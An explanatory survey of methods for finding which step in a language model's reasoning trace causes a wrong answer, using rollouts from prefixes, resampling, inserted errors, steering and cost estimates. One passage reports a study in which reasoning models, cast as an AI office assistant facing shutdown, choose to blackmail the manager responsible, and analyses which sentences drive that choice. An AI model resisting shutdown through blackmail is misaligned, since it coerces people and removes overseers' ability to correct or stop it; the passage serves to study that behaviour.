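Testing every prefix of a long trace takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search instead. The program samples rollouts from the middle of the trace. If enough of them succeed, it looks for the error in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half, repeating the process within the chosen half. A 50-step trace takes at most six rounds, so the program skips at least 88% of the prefixes.

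The method assumes that the success rate falls once and stays down. Suppose the rates after each of eight steps are 0.70, 0.68, 0.05, 0.06, 0.55, 0.52, 0.08 and 0.03, because the model made an error at step 3, corrected it at step 5 and made another at step 7. With a cut-off of 0.3, a search that starts at step 4 finds a low rate, moves back and ends at step 3. A search that starts at step 5 finds a high rate, moves forward and ends at step 7. The model made an error at both steps, but only the one at step 7 affected the final answer.

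Labeling every step from the search result adds another mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual rule of labeling all steps before the first error as correct and all later steps as wrong. If the search identified step 3 as the first error, this rule would label the model's correction at step 5 as wrong.

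Too few rollouts can also misdirect the search. If a prefix has a 20% chance of success, three rollouts will all fail about half the time. *MM-PRM* (2025) warns that labels from rollouts are unstable for this reason, especially on long chains of reasoning.

### Three locations that people confuse

"Where the model went wrong" can mean the first logically wrong step, the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, or the point where failure becomes predictable. These are all different in the invented trace below. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 4 or 6, and the correct answer is 333. The last column shows the risk of failure that a detector estimates from token probabilities. The detector raises an alarm when the risk is above 0.5.

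| Step | What the model writes | Success rate after it | Detector's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | There are 250 multiples of 4. | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1,000 / 6 is about 166.7, so there are 167 multiples of 6. | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 3 | But 6 × 167 = 1,002, so there are only 166. | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Some numbers are in both groups, so I'll list them all and count. | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 20, 24, … | 0.20 | 0.63 |
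| 6 | … 144, 148, 152, 156, … | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 7 | That makes 332 numbers. | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The first wrong step is step 2, but the model corrects it immediately. The largest drop comes at step 4, which contains no false statement. Listing the numbers would work, but this model can rarely write out hundreds of numbers without a mistake. The detector flags step 5, after the model has started the list. The model makes the mistake that causes the wrong final answer only at step 6, where it leaves out 150.

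Correcting step 2 would barely improve the chance of success, while steering the model away from the list at step 4 would restore most of what was lost. The alarm at step 5 is useful for stopping the attempt early, but it doesn't show what to change. Its position also depends on the detector, since one that responds to problem difficulty could raise an alarm before the model has written anything.

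*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts whether an answer will be correct from the shape of the trace's uncertainty, with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models on GSM8K and a logic test. Even an accurate prediction doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so a researcher would still need rollouts to find out which step to change.

### Single tokens that change the answer

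In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the test to every token. They chose 30 questions from each of seven tasks and had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question. At each position in a response, they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each token. They combined the final answers into a distribution for that position, then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution along the text.

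They found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flip task. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, the most likely answer was Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In another response, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

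Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a response avoids every token that would greatly change the likely answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. These figures may be too low because the published calculation weights each sampled continuation by its probability, although probable continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few of the 30 continuations could then receive most of the weight, and the answer distributions would change more by chance. GPT-3.5 also had no reasoning training, and a reasoning model might recover from many of these changes.

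### Plans matter more than calculations

*Thought Anchors* applies the test to sentences in reasoning traces. The researchers chose ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and sampled 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

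Researchers measured how much a sentence matters by comparing the model's final answers when it keeps the sentence with its answers when it writes something else in its place. They left out replacements with nearly the same meaning, because these show little about the original sentence's effect. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier one affected the answers most. Calculations mattered less, probably because the plan had often already determined them.

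One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts with 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal and then to binary.

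When the researchers cut the trace short and forced an immediate answer, they missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had announced the conversion but not yet done it. Across all the traces, forced answers made calculations look most important. This method shows only what the model would answer at that point, whereas rollouts let it continue reasoning and show where that leads.

The main results come from only 20 traces. The comparison is also weakest for sentences that the model almost always writes. If 95 of the 100 rollouts contain an equivalent sentence, only five show what happens without it.

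### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may not remove the idea, since the model can write it again later. In the counting problem, resampling step 4 might replace the decision to list all the numbers with a harmless remark, only for the model to make the same decision two steps later. The success rate would barely change, so the decision would look unimportant.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace can't show what caused an outcome. They resample until an idea no longer appears anywhere in the trace, count how many interventions this takes, and measure the outcome only in rollouts without the idea.

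One study tested four reasoning models on a fictional scenario in which an AI office assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the manager responsible. The study used 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail, with 100 rollouts sampled per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect. Without the repeated resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

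The large effect of plans is partly an artifact of the measure, because a rollout that never mentions a blackmail plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever made the plan disappear. The small effect of self-preservation sentences is more informative, because a model could easily leave them out and still choose blackmail.

The same study shows why researchers should be careful with text they write themselves. To add doubt to a trace, for example, Macar and colleagues either inserted a handwritten sentence or sampled sentences from the model at that point until one expressed doubt. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other traces, had effects close to zero. The model's own sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten insertions had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. A step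 may therefore have mattered even if a handwritten correction doesn't prevent the failure.

Some failures have no decisive step. Another experiment used 40 MMLU questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to choose that wrong answer. The same model, now without the hint, received longer and longer parts of traces that it had written with the hint but that never mentioned it. The share of rollouts with the wrong answer usually rose gradually. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often with the hint. A program that finds the largest drop would still pick out a step in these traces, but changing that step alone would probably not help much.

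### Errors that researchers insert

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step matters most. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They counted everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively" as the first step, which could be more than a thousand tokens long. They then had the model answer from that step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The gap was 43 points on the hardest questions and 33 on the easiest.

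Some of this gap may come from differences in question difficulty within each group, so the researchers also inserted errors. They took the text of a correct final solution, removed the statement of the answer and used the rest as the first step. In one version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. Accuracy was 28.5% with the altered text and 94.8% with the unaltered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

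Models evidently often accept a wrong result near the start of a trace. But the inserted text was an almost complete solution, unlike most first steps. The researchers also didn't insert the same errors later in the trace, so the experiment can't show that the beginning is especially vulnerable.

The effect was milder on their benchmark of 53 wrong first steps, which includes only errors that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or only two to six questions, and the largest Qwen3 model lost none.

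*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) altered correct traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some edits added a wrong step or a false fact, and others inserted random characters or unrelated text. Nine open reasoning models then continued each of their own altered traces eight times. In most conditions, most of the eight continuations were correct on nearly every problem. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovery sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace.

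These results are much more reassuring than the 28.5% figure, but they come from easier problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, while Liao and colleagues used questions near the limit of the models' ability. Wrong steps may well cause failure more often on harder problems.

Errors also look smaller in the success curve when the model can recover from them. If the model repairs a mistake in nine of ten rollouts, the success rate falls by at most about a tenth, even if the original attempt failed entirely because of that mistake. Reading a sample of the rollouts shows whether the model repaired the error or reached its answer without relying on it.

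Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the outcome. When another model paraphrased the traces, accuracy fell, apparently because the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt that help models correct themselves. A researcher who inserts an error should therefore also test an edit that changes only the wording.

### Steering before and after the answer settles

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, intervened in the hidden states instead of the text. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. Llama 3.2 3B correctly worked out that the book cost 25.00, so the correct answer was a 3% profit. But at token 114 it wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and its final answer was a 3% loss.

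The researchers compared hidden states from 500 generations that reached a chosen answer with those from 500 that didn't. They added the average difference to the model's hidden states as it generated text, and sampled ten continuations from each position. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across positions, steering success correlated with the original probability of that answer (0.57, with both on logarithmic scales).

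The steering result agrees with the rollouts that the decision occurs at "loss", but the researchers steered only four examples. The failure of steering after token 114 also doesn't show that the model's internal state had become fixed, because "loss" was already in the text and the model may have continued in line with it.

Zur and colleagues also trained probes to predict the distribution of answers without sampling rollouts. Probes on Llama's own states had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes on another model's states for the same text. This suggests that Llama's states contain information about its likely answer that isn't in the text. But the test used held-out tokens, not held-out questions, and neighbouring tokens in a trace tend to have similar distributions. A test on new questions would show whether a probe could replace the rollouts.

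### Correcting, inserting and changing the problem size

If correcting step 4 in a failed trace raises the success rate from 0.11 to 0.68, the failure depended largely on that step. If inserting the faulty step into a successful trace lowers the success rate, the step can cause a failure there too. An error may have an effect in only one of these tests. For example, a wrong sum may ruin a trace that never checks it but do no harm in one that does. Inserting false totals in the running-sum task made later errors more likely.

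A correction should change only the suspected step and give the model no other information. The proof-search prompt for satisfiability problems did give extra information, because it told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable. It also helps to have the model rewrite the step without a correction. If this works as well as the correction, the first version was probably an unlucky choice, and the model didn't need outside help.

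*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) automates part of this. A trained grader scores each prefix, and the model rewrites the trace from the step with the lowest score. But that step may not be the one that caused the failure. If the grader reproduced the rates 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.11 and 0.09 exactly, the model would restart at step 5 and keep the bad step 4. Restarting at the step where the score drops most would avoid this.

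Researchers can also repeat the test at neighbouring complexity levels to see whether the decisive step shifts. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solutions for eight and ten disks begin with the same 255 moves. The largest disk moves at move 128 with eight disks and at move 512 with ten.

| Where the success rate drops | Likely source of the trouble |
| --- | --- |
| Move 128 in both towers | That particular move, or the amount of text before it |
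| Move 128 with eight disks, move 512 with ten | Moving the largest disk |
| Earlier with ten disks than with eight | The larger puzzle makes the same moves less reliable |

The researcher can separate the two explanations in the top row by starting the model just before move 128 without the earlier text. The studies by Bigelow, Macar, Liao, Zur and their colleagues all used fixed sets of questions or scenarios, so their results can't show how a decisive step moves as a task grows.

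### When every rollout follows the same strategy

Fifty rollouts may contain 50 different texts but only one idea. Cheng (2026), in *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search*, groups partial solutions that follow the same strategy into "basins", and calculates the effective number of basins as

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of partial solutions in each basin. If 45 of 50 follow one strategy and five follow another, N is about 1.4.

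Cheng studied Tree of Thoughts, a method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best ones. On 300 multi-step reasoning problems, the effective number of basins, a measure of variety, was only 38% of the number of partial solutions. Penalising strategies that the search had already used raised Qwen3-27B's accuracy from 43% to 65% on a game of making 24 from four numbers. On the multi-step problems, another model's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.0%, but the effective number of basins stayed almost the same (6.86 and 6.85), so greater variety can't explain that gain.

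Plain sampling can similarly miss some kinds of solution. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, used versions of the 24 game with at least four kinds of solution. Sixteen samples from Qwen3-8B covered about 62% of the kinds on average. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which makes sampling more random, increased this coverage by less than one percentage point.

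Rollouts that share a strategy still give a fair estimate of how often the model would succeed from a prefix, but a low success rate doesn't show that the prefix has ruled out a correct answer. Suppose 98% of rollouts follow a method that never works and 2% follow one that always does. The success rate is 0.02, and sampling more rollouts would only estimate it more precisely. Suggesting the other method, however, might raise it almost to 1.

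A better test is to start rollouts from before and after the suspected step, and to suggest a different method at the start of each. If the success rate is then high from both points, the step led the model to choose a worse strategy but left the problem solvable. This is a planning error, like the decision to list every number in the counting problem.

### What the rollouts cost

Suppose a researcher has 100 failed traces of 50 steps, with 100 tokens per step. Sampling 50 rollouts after every step takes 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 rollouts. If each rollout is as long as the rest of the original trace, they average 2,450 tokens and total about 613 million. The real total could be higher, because failing models often write more.

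| Method | Rollouts | Generated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 rollouts after every step | 250,000 | about 613 million |
| Binary search, six prefixes per trace | 30,000 | about 74 million |
| 20 rollouts after every fifth step, then 50 at six prefixes around the largest fall | 50,000 | about 119 million |
| 50 forced answers of 20 tokens after every step | 250,000 | 5 million |

By the same estimate, *Thought Anchors* needed about 600 million tokens for only 20 traces, because it used 100 rollouts and far more steps per trace. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, or about $2, per response. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives a figure of up to 20 million tokens per training example when rollouts guide a search.

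The two-stage method in the table takes more compute than binary search, but it can show the success rate recovering and then falling again. It can still miss an error that the model makes and repairs within the same five steps. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) says that fixed rollout budgets are wasteful and varies the number of rollouts. For example, a researcher who only needs to know whether a prefix's success rate is above one half can stop after ten failures in a row, but needs many more rollouts if the rate is near one half.

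Forced answers take less than 1% of the compute of full rollouts, and Fang and colleagues found that the model's confidence in such an answer helps indicate whether a partial solution is on track. But forced answers would not have revealed the change of plan in the binary-digit problem, so they are more useful for choosing which traces to examine than for deciding which step caused a failure.
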